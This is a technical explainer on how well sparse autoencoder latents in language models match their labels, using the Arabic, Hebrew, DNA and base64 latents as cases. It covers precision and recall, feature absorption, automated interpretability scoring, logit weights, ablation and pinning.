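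Bricken and colleagues report that most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. This measure gives strong activations more weight than weak ones, which can change the result considerably. In a simplified example, every activation of A/1/3450 is either 0.5, with 25% of those tokens Arabic, or 6, with 98% Arabic. About 23% of the activations would have to be weak to match the actual share of active tokens that are Arabic, 81%. Weighting each token by its activation would raise that share to 96%.

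There is good reason to give strong activations more weight in a one-layer model, because a latent's effect on a token's logit is roughly proportional to its activation, which makes its effect on the token's odds exponential. If each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit, an activation of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65, while one of 5 multiplies them by 148. *Towards Monosemanticity* acknowledges that it has no watertight argument that larger activations have larger effects in deeper models.

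Even in a one-layer model, a large change in a logit doesn't always improve the prediction much. Deep in an Arabic passage, the correct next token may already have a probability near 1. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 98% raises the probability to 99.9% and reduces the loss by only 0.02 nats. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token at 50% raises it to 62% and reduces the loss by 0.22 nats. Weak activations could therefore matter more than the weighted plot suggests if they tend to occur where the model's predictions are uncertain.

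The weighting is also the wrong measure for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, because they need to know what share of its activations are false alarms. Based on the proxy, 19% of the Arabic latent's activations are false alarms. A threshold of 5 would reduce this to 2%, but the detector would miss more Arabic.

Templeton and colleagues did not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful. They found that rounding them down to zero could improve specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error. However, squared error is a poor test of whether weak activations carry meaning, because removing an activation of size *a* adds roughly *a*² to the error. Removing an activation of 0.5 therefore adds only about a hundredth as much error as removing one of 5, even if both are equally informative.

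There is direct evidence that weak activations carry information. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an "intruder" test on latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The evaluator reads five short passages and has to pick the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it with strengths from the same tenth of its activations. Human evaluators were right 65% of the time on average across 56 latents, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing.

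Language models taking the test did worse on the weakest activations than on the strongest, by up to 20%, but still clearly better than chance. For the most interpretable latents, their accuracy stayed above 75% even on the weakest activations. The four activating passages always came from the same range, so these results don't show that a latent's weak and strong activations mean the same thing. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second version in which all five passages activated the latent but one came from a different range. When four passages came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, a language model identified the odd one 51% of the time. It should have done no better than chance if most latents only marked whether a single property was present.

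### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often label a unit by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues considered this a weakness of their own earlier work, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples but have other meanings at lower activations. Someone who read only the strongest examples for the Arabic latent would see the activation range where 98% of the tokens are Arabic and miss the weaker range where 25% are.

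To test how well labels fit lower activations, the team divided the activation range of each latent or neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. A blinded team member scored how well 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons matched interpretations based on the whole range. Intervals with higher activations matched better. Many latents were consistent across their whole range, but some were consistent only in the top 60% and rapidly became harder to interpret below that.

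Equal intervals make these latents look better than they would if every activation counted equally, because most activations are small. Suppose a latent's activations become exponentially rarer with strength and average a tenth of the maximum. About 98% of them would fall in the bottom 40% of the range. Even if the latent fit its label throughout the top 60% of the range, it could still fail to fit it on most of the tokens where it fires.

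"Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that a latent may behave this way because its direction is slightly off from the right one. A latent that is 20 degrees off would still pick up 94% of the intended signal (the cosine of 20 degrees), but it could also pick up as much as 34% of another signal (the sine). The intended signal would then produce the strongest activations, and the other would appear only among the weaker ones.

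Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how the choice of examples affects labels written by a language model. For each of more than 500 latents, they tested the label on 100 passages that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its activations, and 100 that did not. Labels based only on the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive passages but missed many of the weaker activations. A test using only strong activations would not have revealed this problem. Sampling examples from the whole range helped, but sometimes produced labels that were too broad.

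### When there is no proxy

When no simple rule can identify a context, a language model can replace the proxy. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of their four latents, and it rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the descriptions.

Other methods also include text on which the latent is inactive. In a detection test, a language model uses a description of the latent to predict which passages activate it. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. The share of active passages that the model accepts in a detection test estimates specificity, with the model's judgement replacing the proxy. The inactive passages help catch descriptions that are too broad, because those descriptions also fit some of the inactive passages.

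However, inactive passages chosen at random may make the test too easy. For the Hebrew latent, most of them would be in English, so even a label as broad as "non-Latin scripts" would correctly exclude them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder cases, in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. It also uses two language models, each of which tests the descriptions written by the other.

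Researchers still differ in which activations they sample. *DECODE* (2026) uses five examples from each quarter of a latent's activations, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o score latents using only their strongest contexts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also bases its descriptions on the ten sentences with the strongest activations, and found that procedural choices account for most of the variation in automated scores.

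Mixing the strongest examples with random text does not solve the problem, because it mainly tests whether a label can distinguish large activations from zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether evaluation methods detect labels that are too narrow or too broad, and found that this kind of sampling fails. Sampling the whole range but recording only whether the latent is active also loses information. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) showed this with 80 artificial features that could be strongly active, moderately active or inactive. For each feature, it compared a correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. Both explanations correctly identify when the feature is active, so they get the same yes-or-no score.

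The intruder test does not use written labels and can be run separately for each range of activation. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it this way to a protein model, with six trials for each tenth of a latent's activations. But a high score shows only that the active passages have something recognisable in common, so it cannot confirm a particular label such as "Hebrew script".

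Automated scores can be very repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran one automated test on the same autoencoder with five different random seeds and got an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But he could not check whether the scores were correct, because that would require latents whose true meanings are known, and the artificial data that supplies known features contains no natural language for a model to read.

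## Does the latent fire whenever the context is present?

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of the context's tokens on which the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues could have used the proxies to measure this share directly, but they reported a correlation instead. For Arabic, they used the proxy to mark each of about 40 million tokens as Arabic or not, then computed the Pearson correlation between these marks and the activations of A/1/3450. They point out that a correlation reflects both specificity and sensitivity, and also depends on the strength of each activation.

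| Latent | Correlation with its proxy | Explanation for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects real DNA that contains spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
| Arabic | 0.74 | Other latents cover some of the Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another latent covers the first byte of many Hebrew letters |
| base64 | 0.38 | The proxy accepts too much, including hexadecimal |

If the explanations for DNA and base64 are right, a better proxy would raise both correlations. It would raise those for Arabic and Hebrew less, because these latents don't fire on part of their script. The team offered the Hebrew explanation tentatively, and only for part of the shortfall.

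### What a correlation hides

A correlation of 0.74 doesn't show whether the latent misses Arabic text or fires on other text. To see why, suppose that the latent is simply on or off. Let *a* be the share of tokens on which it is active, *c* the share that belong to the context, and *j* the share for which both are true. The correlation is then

$$r=\frac{j-ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}}$$

For Arabic, *a* and *c* are both around 0.001, so their product is about one in a million and hardly matters next to *j*. Dropping it, and treating 1 − *a* and 1 − *c* as 1, gives

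$$r\approx\frac{j}{\sqrt{ac}}=\sqrt{\frac{j}{a}\times\frac{j}{c}}$$

The first fraction under the root is the precision and the second is the recall. The Arabic latent has a precision of 81%, so a correlation of 0.74 would imply a recall of 0.74²/0.81, or about 68%. A latent with a precision of about 68% and a recall of 81% would have the same correlation.

The 68% is only an illustration, because the real correlation is calculated from the sizes of the activations. If those sizes were spread evenly between zero and the maximum, on Arabic and other text alike, the same correlation would imply a recall of about 90%, because variation in size lowers the correlation even when the latent misses nothing. But the false alarms are mostly weak, which raises the correlation and so lowers the recall it implies. In the previous section's simplified example, where every activation is either 0.5 or 6,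 the recall would be about 60%.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a latent's recall for a rare context can't be much below the square of its correlation with the proxy for that context, whatever the sizes of the activations. Measured against their proxies, the Arabic latent's recall is therefore at least about 55% and the DNA latent's at least about 64%. The lower limits for Hebrew and base64 would be 30% and 14% if the team reduced those proxies to a yes or no in the same way. These limits leave wide ranges, and directly counting how often each latent is active on the tokens its proxy accepts would have been more informative.

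### What fires in the gaps

In the random examples of Arabic text that Bricken and colleagues examined, A/1/3450 does not fire on five occurrences of the prefix ال ("al-", meaning "the"). Another latent, A/1/3134, fires in exactly those places. A/1/1466 also fires on Arabic and related scripts.

A/1/3450 also misses some Arabic tokens because of how the tokenizer splits letters. When a letter is split into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last one, and A/1/3399 fires on the first. This could lower A/1/3450's sensitivity considerably. For example, if the tokenizer split half of all Arabic characters in two and gave each of the others a single token, a third of the tokens would be first halves, and A/1/3450 could have a sensitivity of at most 67%.

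The division makes sense for predicting the next token, because the first half of a letter has to be completed, whereas a new letter can begin after a whole letter or a second half. Bricken and colleagues found the same arrangement for Chinese, where one latent fires on complete characters and final pieces, and another fires on first pieces and predicts what completes them. For Hebrew, A/1/1016 fires on `\xd7`, the first byte of most Hebrew characters, and predicts the second.

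The DNA latent doesn't share its context with other latents in this way. It may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active latent. In the sample that the team used to compare the latent with its proxy, the one case where the proxy fired and the latent didn't was real DNA, and the latent began firing on the next token. Missing two tokens means missing a third of a six-token sequence, but only 2% of a 100-token one. The late start may not be a fault in the latent, since `CAT` alone is weak evidence of DNA and the proxy itself requires at least two tokens.

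A companion latent explains a gap well only if it is also specific to the context. The dictionary has 4,096 latents, so some latent will probably be active in any gap, and finding one there is weak evidence. Bricken and colleagues do describe A/1/3134 as specific to Arabic script. A stricter test would choose a group of latents using one sample of text and measure the group's precision and recall on another.

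Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used a similar method to find groups of latents that share a concept. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of one latent, then two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they counted the concept as split. In one dictionary, for example, one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Such a split does little harm, because a researcher can easily state which latent covers which tokens.

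### Feature absorption

Other gaps look arbitrary. For example, a latent may fire on nearly every word that begins with S but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues named the cause "feature absorption". It can occur when a specific feature (the child) implies a more general one (the parent), as the word "short" implies a word that begins with S.

They first produced the effect in a toy model with four features, whose directions were at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first was present. The autoencoder still learned the first feature's direction correctly, but the latent for it now fired only when the second feature was absent.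 The second feature's latent learned a direction that combined both features. The other two features, which were still independent, were unaffected.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Let **p** be the parent's direction and **c** the child's, both of length one. When both features are present, the activations to reconstruct are **p** + **c**, and the autoencoder can do this in two ways:

- One latent has direction **p** and the other **c**. Both fire with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2.
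- One latent has direction **p** and the other **p** + **c**. Only the second fires, again with strength 1, for a total penalty of 1.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the training loss favours the second. The parent latent's encoder direction is **p** − **c**, which keeps the latent inactive when the child is present. This gives 1 when only the parent is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are.

Chanin and colleagues proved that the change can happen gradually. Let *δ* run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with the parent's encoder reading **p** − *δ***c** and the child's decoder direction equal to **c** + *δ***p**. The reconstruction stays exact throughout, and the average penalty from the two latents is

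$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta)+P(\text{parent alone})$$

This falls steadily as *δ* rises. In the toy model, where the two features occur together 5% of the time and the parent occurs alone 20% of the time, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25. Training can therefore reach full absorption in small steps that each lower the loss.

In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer as it absorbs the parent, but Bricken and colleagues fixed every direction at length one. Fixing the length weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. The vector **p** + **c** has length √2, so a latent with a direction of length one has to fire with strength 1.41 to reproduce it. That is still less than 2, and the average penalty in the toy model would fall from 0.30 to about 0.27.

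Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature vary in strength, the parent latent still fired when the child was present, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it didn't fire at all if the parent feature was weak enough. When they let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 in examples that contained both. A yes-or-no count of misses would leave out these weaker activations, but a correlation that uses activation sizes would reflect them.

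### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on it. Each prompt listed words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property directly from the model's activations. Unlike the Arabic proxy, a probe shows whether information in the text is also present inside the model.

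In one dictionary, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", though a probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activity.

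Two ablations showed that the model used this contribution. The researchers measured how far the correct letter's logit exceeded the average of the other letters' logits. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced this gap far more than removing any other latent did. When they removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The effect had therefore come from the "starts with S" part of the latent, not from something else about the word "short".

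The team measured how common this is with an absorption rate, which is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigned to the letter. To find these cases, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

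The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it omits partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's role. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it writes its answer. SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a related score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes it as the fraction of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover.

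First-letter latents also tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and tended towards the reverse in those with many. This trade-off matters for the Arabic latent because Bricken and colleagues prioritised specificity, and a strong sparsity penalty favours specificity at the expense of sensitivity.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" differently, for specific features, such as apple, banana and pear, that collapse into a shared direction for fruit. If *k* children are present and each adds detail of size *α* to the shared direction, they calculate that a single parent latent adds *λ* + *α*²*k* to the loss, where *λ* is the penalty for each active latent and *α*²*k* is the error from losing the detail. Separate child latents add *λk*, so the parent alone gives a lower loss when *λ* exceeds *α*²*k*/(*k* − 1).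 Here the specific latents disappear, whereas in the "short" example the specific latent survives and the general one has a gap in where it fires.

### Is the "al-" gap a case of absorption?

The gap looks like what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. The Arabic prefix implies Arabic script, but the general latent doesn't fire on it, and a narrower latent fires instead. However, there are only five examples. Another possible explanation is that the transformer itself represents "the" in Arabic as a separate feature because different words follow it.

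Bricken and colleagues considered this question for English. Their larger dictionaries contain many latents for a common word in a particular kind of text, such as "the" in physics. They acknowledged that the L1 penalty may push the autoencoder too far towards such narrow latents, since activating one latent for "the" in physics is sparser than activating one for "the" and another for physics. But they thought the transformer probably does represent some of these combinations separately. If it had only a "the" feature and a physics feature, it would have to add their effects on the logits, while a separate feature for the combination allows sharper predictions.

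The tests that Chanin and colleagues used on "short" would work here too. Researchers could:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise Arabic script from the 512 neuron activations, and check that it classifies "al-" correctly.
2. Multiply A/1/3134's activation on "al-" by the component of its direction that lies along the probe's direction, and compare the result with what A/1/3450 contributes on other Arabic tokens.
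3. Set A/1/3134 to zero on "al-" and measure how much the logits of Arabic tokens fall.
4. Remove the probe's direction from A/1/3134 and repeat the ablation. Under absorption, most of the effect on Arabic tokens in general should disappear.

A positive result would show that A/1/3134 carries the Arabic signal where A/1/3450 doesn't fire. It wouldn't fully rule out the other explanation, because a separate feature for "the in Arabic" could also have a direction close to the Arabic script direction. Retraining the autoencoder with several values of *λ* would help distinguish the two explanations. If A/1/3450 began to fire on "al-" as *λ* fell, the penalty would be the likely cause of the gap.

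The encoder vectors provide weaker evidence of absorption. In the toy model, absorption makes the parent latent's encoder vector point away from the child but leaves its decoder direction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in the three base64 latents, whose encoder vectors are further apart than their decoder directions. But a latent's encoder and decoder vectors often differ. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the study on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. Chanin and colleagues also warn that such differences may have causes other than absorption.

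A detector that uses A/1/3450 to mark every Arabic token will miss a very common prefix. It will still usually succeed at flagging Arabic passages, because most of them contain other tokens on which the latent fires.

### Sensitivity in larger models

Latents with less clear-cut contexts can fail to fire anywhere in a relevant passage. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal report of preliminary results, revisited the four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues had tested for specificity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each latent's concept was to 160,000 128-token snippets of text. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to study. For the other three concepts (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions), the report used snippets rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance and counted a success if the latent fired anywhere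 in the snippet.

Most of the time, the latent didn't fire when the context was present. The brain sciences latent, for example, didn't fire anywhere in a passage about how scar tissue inhibits the growth of nerve fibres. Other latents fired in more of the snippets, but some were less specific to the concept. A latent for the history of tourist attractions did best, firing in every snippet in the top relevance range.

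Anthropic's researchers compared this with the family of Arabic latents in the one-layer model and concluded that one latent's sensitivity does not show how well the whole dictionary represents a concept. They found other latents that fired on some of the missed examples, but could not account for all the clear ones. The labels may partly explain the misses. "Brain sciences" may be too broad a name for what the latent detects, in which case its failure to fire on nerve fibres is weak evidence about its quality.

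Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts and counted how many activated the latent. They applied this test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents.

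Most latents did well, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would activate on five or fewer texts about 15% of the time, but hardly ever on two or fewer, so chance is a much poorer explanation for the lowest scores.

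The quality of the generated texts doesn't seem to explain the low scores either. In a blinded test, people judged 79% of the generated texts that didn't activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The team saw the same trend in seven types of sparse autoencoder. For a given dictionary size, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active per token. The averages exclude latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from two million tokens and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. At the largest size, these two filters together removed 79% of the latents.

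Tian and colleagues' method would probably not reveal the "al-" gap, because the language model would imitate texts on which A/1/3450 already fires, and its imitations would contain plenty of other Arabic tokens. Their method measures whether a latent responds consistently to text like its own examples, while the Arabic proxy measures whether it fires on everything its label implies, so a latent can pass either test and fail the other.

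*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) used paraphrases instead of new texts and reached a different conclusion about dictionary size. It tested TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring latents on each input, and checked whether latents active on a sentence stayed active when the sentence was reworded. In dictionaries trained on GPT-2, an older language model, width was increased from 3,072 to 12,288 together with *k* from 32 to 128. The sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, and that of common ones fell from 0.998 to 0.956.

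They then varied width and *k* separately. Rare latents' sensitivity, averaged over the three widths, fell from 0.645 at *k* = 32 to 0.497 at *k* = 128. Averaged over the values of *k*, it stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 at every width. They suggest that many latents score close to the cut-off when *k* is large, so a small change in wording can push a rare latent below the others. Consistent with this, the latents closest to the cut-off dropped out most often.

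This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowered sensitivity and that having more latents active raised it. The studies differ in their models, dictionary sizes and test texts. Huang and colleagues may also have compared different latents at each *k*, because they defined rare latents as those active on 0.5% to 5% of examples, and raising *k* lets latents fire more often. Their check on the larger Gemma 2 9B gives some support to an effect of width. With *k* fixed at 64, quadrupling the width lowered rare latents' sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647.

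Neither result applies directly to the four latents in A/1. Its autoencoder has no limit on the number of active latents, so one latent can't displace another in the way Huang and colleagues describe. The Arabic latent, active on less than 0.2% of tokens, would also be too uncommon for their "rare" group.

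## What the latent does to the model's predictions

A latent may track Arabic script closely without affecting the model's predictions. The autoencoder's training doesn't use those predictions, so if a latent makes more likely the same kind of text that activates it, that is separate evidence for its label. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by calculating each latent's effect from the model's weights, removing the latent, and forcing it on.

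### Logit weights

A latent with direction **d** and activation *a* contributes *a***d** to the reconstructed neuron activations. The MLP output matrix, *W*_down, maps this contribution to 128 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the stream's 128 entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The unembedding matrix converts the result into logits.

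Only the division by the standard deviation is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on everything else in the stream. The researchers approximated the scaling with a fixed diagonal matrix, *L*. With *π* for the subtraction of the mean and **d** written as a row, the latent's logit weights are

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}=\mathbf{d}\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

There is one weight for each token in the vocabulary, and an activation of *a* adds roughly *aℓ*ₜ to the logit of token *t*.

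Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between weights matter. The team shifted each latent's weights to make their median zero. A token with a weight of zero can still gain or lose probability. If *p*ₖ is the current probability of token *k*, a small increase in activation changes ln *p*ₜ at the rate

$$\ell_t-\sum_k p_k\,\ell_k$$

which is the token's own weight minus the average weight of the tokens the model currently expects. In the middle of an Arabic passage that average is high, so a token with a weight of zero becomes less likely.

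In a plot that leaves out tokens very rare in the training data, the Arabic latent's weights form a large peak around zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The smaller peak consists of Arabic characters and the byte tokens used to write them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`. This fits where the latent fires, since a new letter can begin after the last token of a letter split across tokens.

The Hebrew latent has a similar second peak, made up of Hebrew characters and incomplete ones such as `\xd7`. The tokens with the highest weights for the DNA latent are all strings of nucleotides, such as `AGT` and `GCC`.

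The base64 latent also has a second peak of tokens highly specific to base64, but its weights change more gradually between the two peaks. Bricken and colleagues explain the gradual change using the token `fr`, which can occur in a base64 string but is also a common abbreviation for French. Any token made of English letters has some chance of appearing both in base64 and elsewhere, whereas an Arabic letter hardly ever appears outside Arabic script.

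The likelihood ratio behind the proxies implies that the ideal weights could differ considerably between tokens. Under the random-character model, each pair of characters has a probability of 1/4,096 in base64. If `fr` made up one in 20,000 tokens of ordinary text, a switch to base64 should raise its log-probability by ln(20,000/4,096), or about 1.6 nats. The log-probability of a rarer pair such as `mF`, at one in 10 million, should rise by 7.8 nats. (Both frequencies are invented.) A good base64 latent should therefore have a modest weight on `fr`. The other two base64 latents favour largely the same tokens, with one exception involving digits.

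### When a large weight has little effect

*Towards Monosemanticity* lists three ways in which logit weights could exaggerate a latent's role:

- The weights may be too small to matter once the model multiplies them by typical activations.
- The latent may be active only where other parts of the model make its favoured tokens extremely unlikely.
- The fixed matrix *L* may be a poor substitute for the real layer normalisation.

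The latent's effect on the model's prediction depends on how probable Arabic would be without it. Suppose the latent adds 3 to the logits of all Arabic tokens, which multiplies the odds of an Arabic token by about 20. If the model would otherwise give Arabic a probability of 10%, the latent raises it to 69%. If the model would otherwise give it one in a million, the latent raises it to only about one in 50,000, which barely changes the prediction.

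The researchers concluded from their ablations that none of the three problems arises in practice. Ablation can detect all three because it uses the latent's real activations on real text and runs the real layer normalisation.

### Ablation

To ablate a latent, the team ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer and used the autoencoder to calculate the latent's activation *a* on each token. They then replaced the neuron activations **x** with

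$$\mathbf{x}-a\,\mathbf{d}$$

on every token, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the log-probability of each actual next token changed. Because they subtracted from the real activations, everything that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stayed in place. The result therefore reflects the loss of one latent and not the dictionary's general errors.

The ablation results are easy to interpret because the model has only one layer. Attention comes before the MLP layer, so nothing after the ablation can move information between tokens. If the latent is active on the second token of a passage, removing that activation can change only the prediction of the third token.

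In one short passage, A/1/3450 was active on every token. Ablating it worsened the predictions of all the Arabic tokens and improved the prediction of the full stop. The latent also made Arabic tokens more likely in other passages from two ranges of activation, with larger effects at higher activations. The only tokens it made less likely there were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

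The latent makes punctuation less probable as a side effect of making Arabic tokens more probable. Suppose the model would give Arabic tokens a combined probability of 50% without the latent, and the latent adds 3 to all their logits. Each Arabic token's log-probability then rises by 0.64 nats, while that of every other token, including the full stop, falls by 2.36. The latent still lowers the average loss if more than about 79% of the next tokens in such contexts are Arabic. That seems likely deep in an Arabic passage, and another latent may partly restore the full stop's probability.

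Bricken and colleagues present these results as passages with coloured underlines rather than as an average change in loss over a large sample. The examples clearly show the direction of the effect but give little idea of its typical size.

The DNA latent fires on `'-` in the string `5'-TCT`, but its proxy does not. When the researchers ablated the latent (turned it off), the model predicted the sequence after this prefix less well. The activation on `'-` therefore helps the model predict the DNA that follows, and "DNA comes next" describes the latent better than "this is DNA".

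*Towards Monosemanticity* reports the same for other latents. A/0/341, for example, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on words such as "special" and "this". Noun phrases follow all of these inputs, which otherwise look mixed, and the latent raises the probability of words such as "denominator". One can also interpret any latent in a one-layer model by what it makes more likely.

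Ablation can also understate a latent's role when several latents have the same effect. Suppose two latents each add 3 to the logits of Arabic tokens, and the model would give Arabic a probability of 50% without either. With both, the probability is 99.8%. Removing one lowers it to 95.3%, which raises the loss by only 0.05 nats when the next token is Arabic. Removing the second as well raises the loss by a further 0.64 nats. Since A/1 has several latents for Arabic script, a small effect from ablating one of them would be weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

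### Pinning

Ablation shows what the model loses without a latent, while pinning tests whether the latent can make the model produce its context when nothing else in the text would prompt it. The team gave the model the text `1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10`, which even a very weak model can continue in an obvious way, then held A/1/3450 at the highest activation they had observed and sampled a continuation. The model produced Arabic text. Bricken's thesis also reports that activating the base64 latent makes the model generate base64.

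The first sampled token is the clearest evidence of the latent's effect, because the text before it contains no Arabic. After that, the model's input includes its own Arabic output, which can activate other Arabic latents and increase the effect. Such loops also arise without pinning. For example, a base64 latent in the smallest dictionary raises the probability of tokens such as `Qg` and `zA`, which would then activate the latent again.

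In this model, the logit weights largely determine the result of pinning. Pinning the latent at activation *c* adds about *cℓ*ₜ to each logit, so if *c* is large and the highest weights belong to Arabic tokens, the model is almost certain to output Arabic. The experiment also shows that, with the real layer normalisation in place, an activation the latent actually reaches is enough to overcome the evidence for the number 11.

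Fixing the Arabic latent at its maximum while the model continues a list of numbers doesn't show that the model ever uses the latent this way. A list of numbers in English text would not normally activate the latent at all, and in real Arabic text other latents would be active alongside it. Templeton and colleagues suspected that the absence of these other latents matters. When they fixed single latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, they usually had to go beyond the observed range to get an interesting result. At extreme values, such as 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

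A one-layer model should also make nearly the same prediction regardless of the text when the latent's value is extreme. The latent's contribution is then far larger than everything else in the residual stream, and layer normalisation shrinks the rest to almost nothing.

The evidence for a downstream effect is much fuller for Arabic than for the other contexts:

| Latent | Logit weights | Ablation | Pinning |
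|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Separate peak of Arabic tokens | Passages at two levels of activation | Arabic text |
| DNA | Nucleotide strings at the top | One case, after `5'-` | No result described |
| base64 | Second peak, with a gradual transition | General statement only | Base64 text |
| Hebrew | Separate peak of Hebrew tokens | No result described | No result described |

The paper's only evidence for the Hebrew latent's effect is its logit weights, but Bricken and colleagues published ablations for all the latents in an interactive viewer.

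### Interference weights

Most of a latent's logit weights lie in the central peak, and few are exactly zero. The researchers suspected that the model would do better if these weights were zero, but that it couldn't make them zero because it had to fit many features and tokens into 128 dimensions. Two random directions in 128 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.09, positive or negative, so even a direction that matches its intended token perfectly would have small weights on all the others. Among 10,000 random tokens, the largest accidental similarity would be about 0.34.

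Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested whether interference could explain the plots. They trained a small network to copy 100 features through a layer of only 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. They removed the connections one at a time and measured the change in loss to find which ones the network needed. The useful connections formed a small group to the right of a large central mass of interference, much as in the Hebrew latent's plot.

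The base64 plot was harder to reproduce because its useful weights seem to overlap with the interference. Olah and colleagues got such an overlap by replacing the copying task with one in which each output depended on several inputs. They stopped training the copying network early because this gave a closer match. They described the whole note as preliminary. Their experiments show that interference can produce plots like those from 2023, though other causes might too.

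If useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, a size cutoff won't separate them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found that keeping only the large weights didn't separate them in a trained one-layer transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. They measured a weight's usefulness by how much the average loss rose when they removed it, and called the weight harmful if the loss fell.

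For a weight *w* from a latent to one token, the change in loss has an exact formula. If the latent's activation is *a* and the token's probability is *p*, removing the weight changes the loss on that prediction by

$$\ln\!\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-aw})\big)$$

plus *aw* if the token really does come next. Take a weight that adds 3 to the logit of a token that never comes next. If the token's probability is one in a million even with this help, removing the weight improves the loss by only about a millionth of a nat. Training therefore has very little reason to correct a large weight on a token that is implausible anyway.

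Turner and colleagues examined the direct path from input tokens to logits, which bypasses the MLP layer. They found that the largest weight from the token `IN` favours `utions`, which never follows `IN` in the training data. Similarly, a latent that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these weights were useless or harmful. Someone who labelled this latent from its top output tokens could have called it an Arabic latent.

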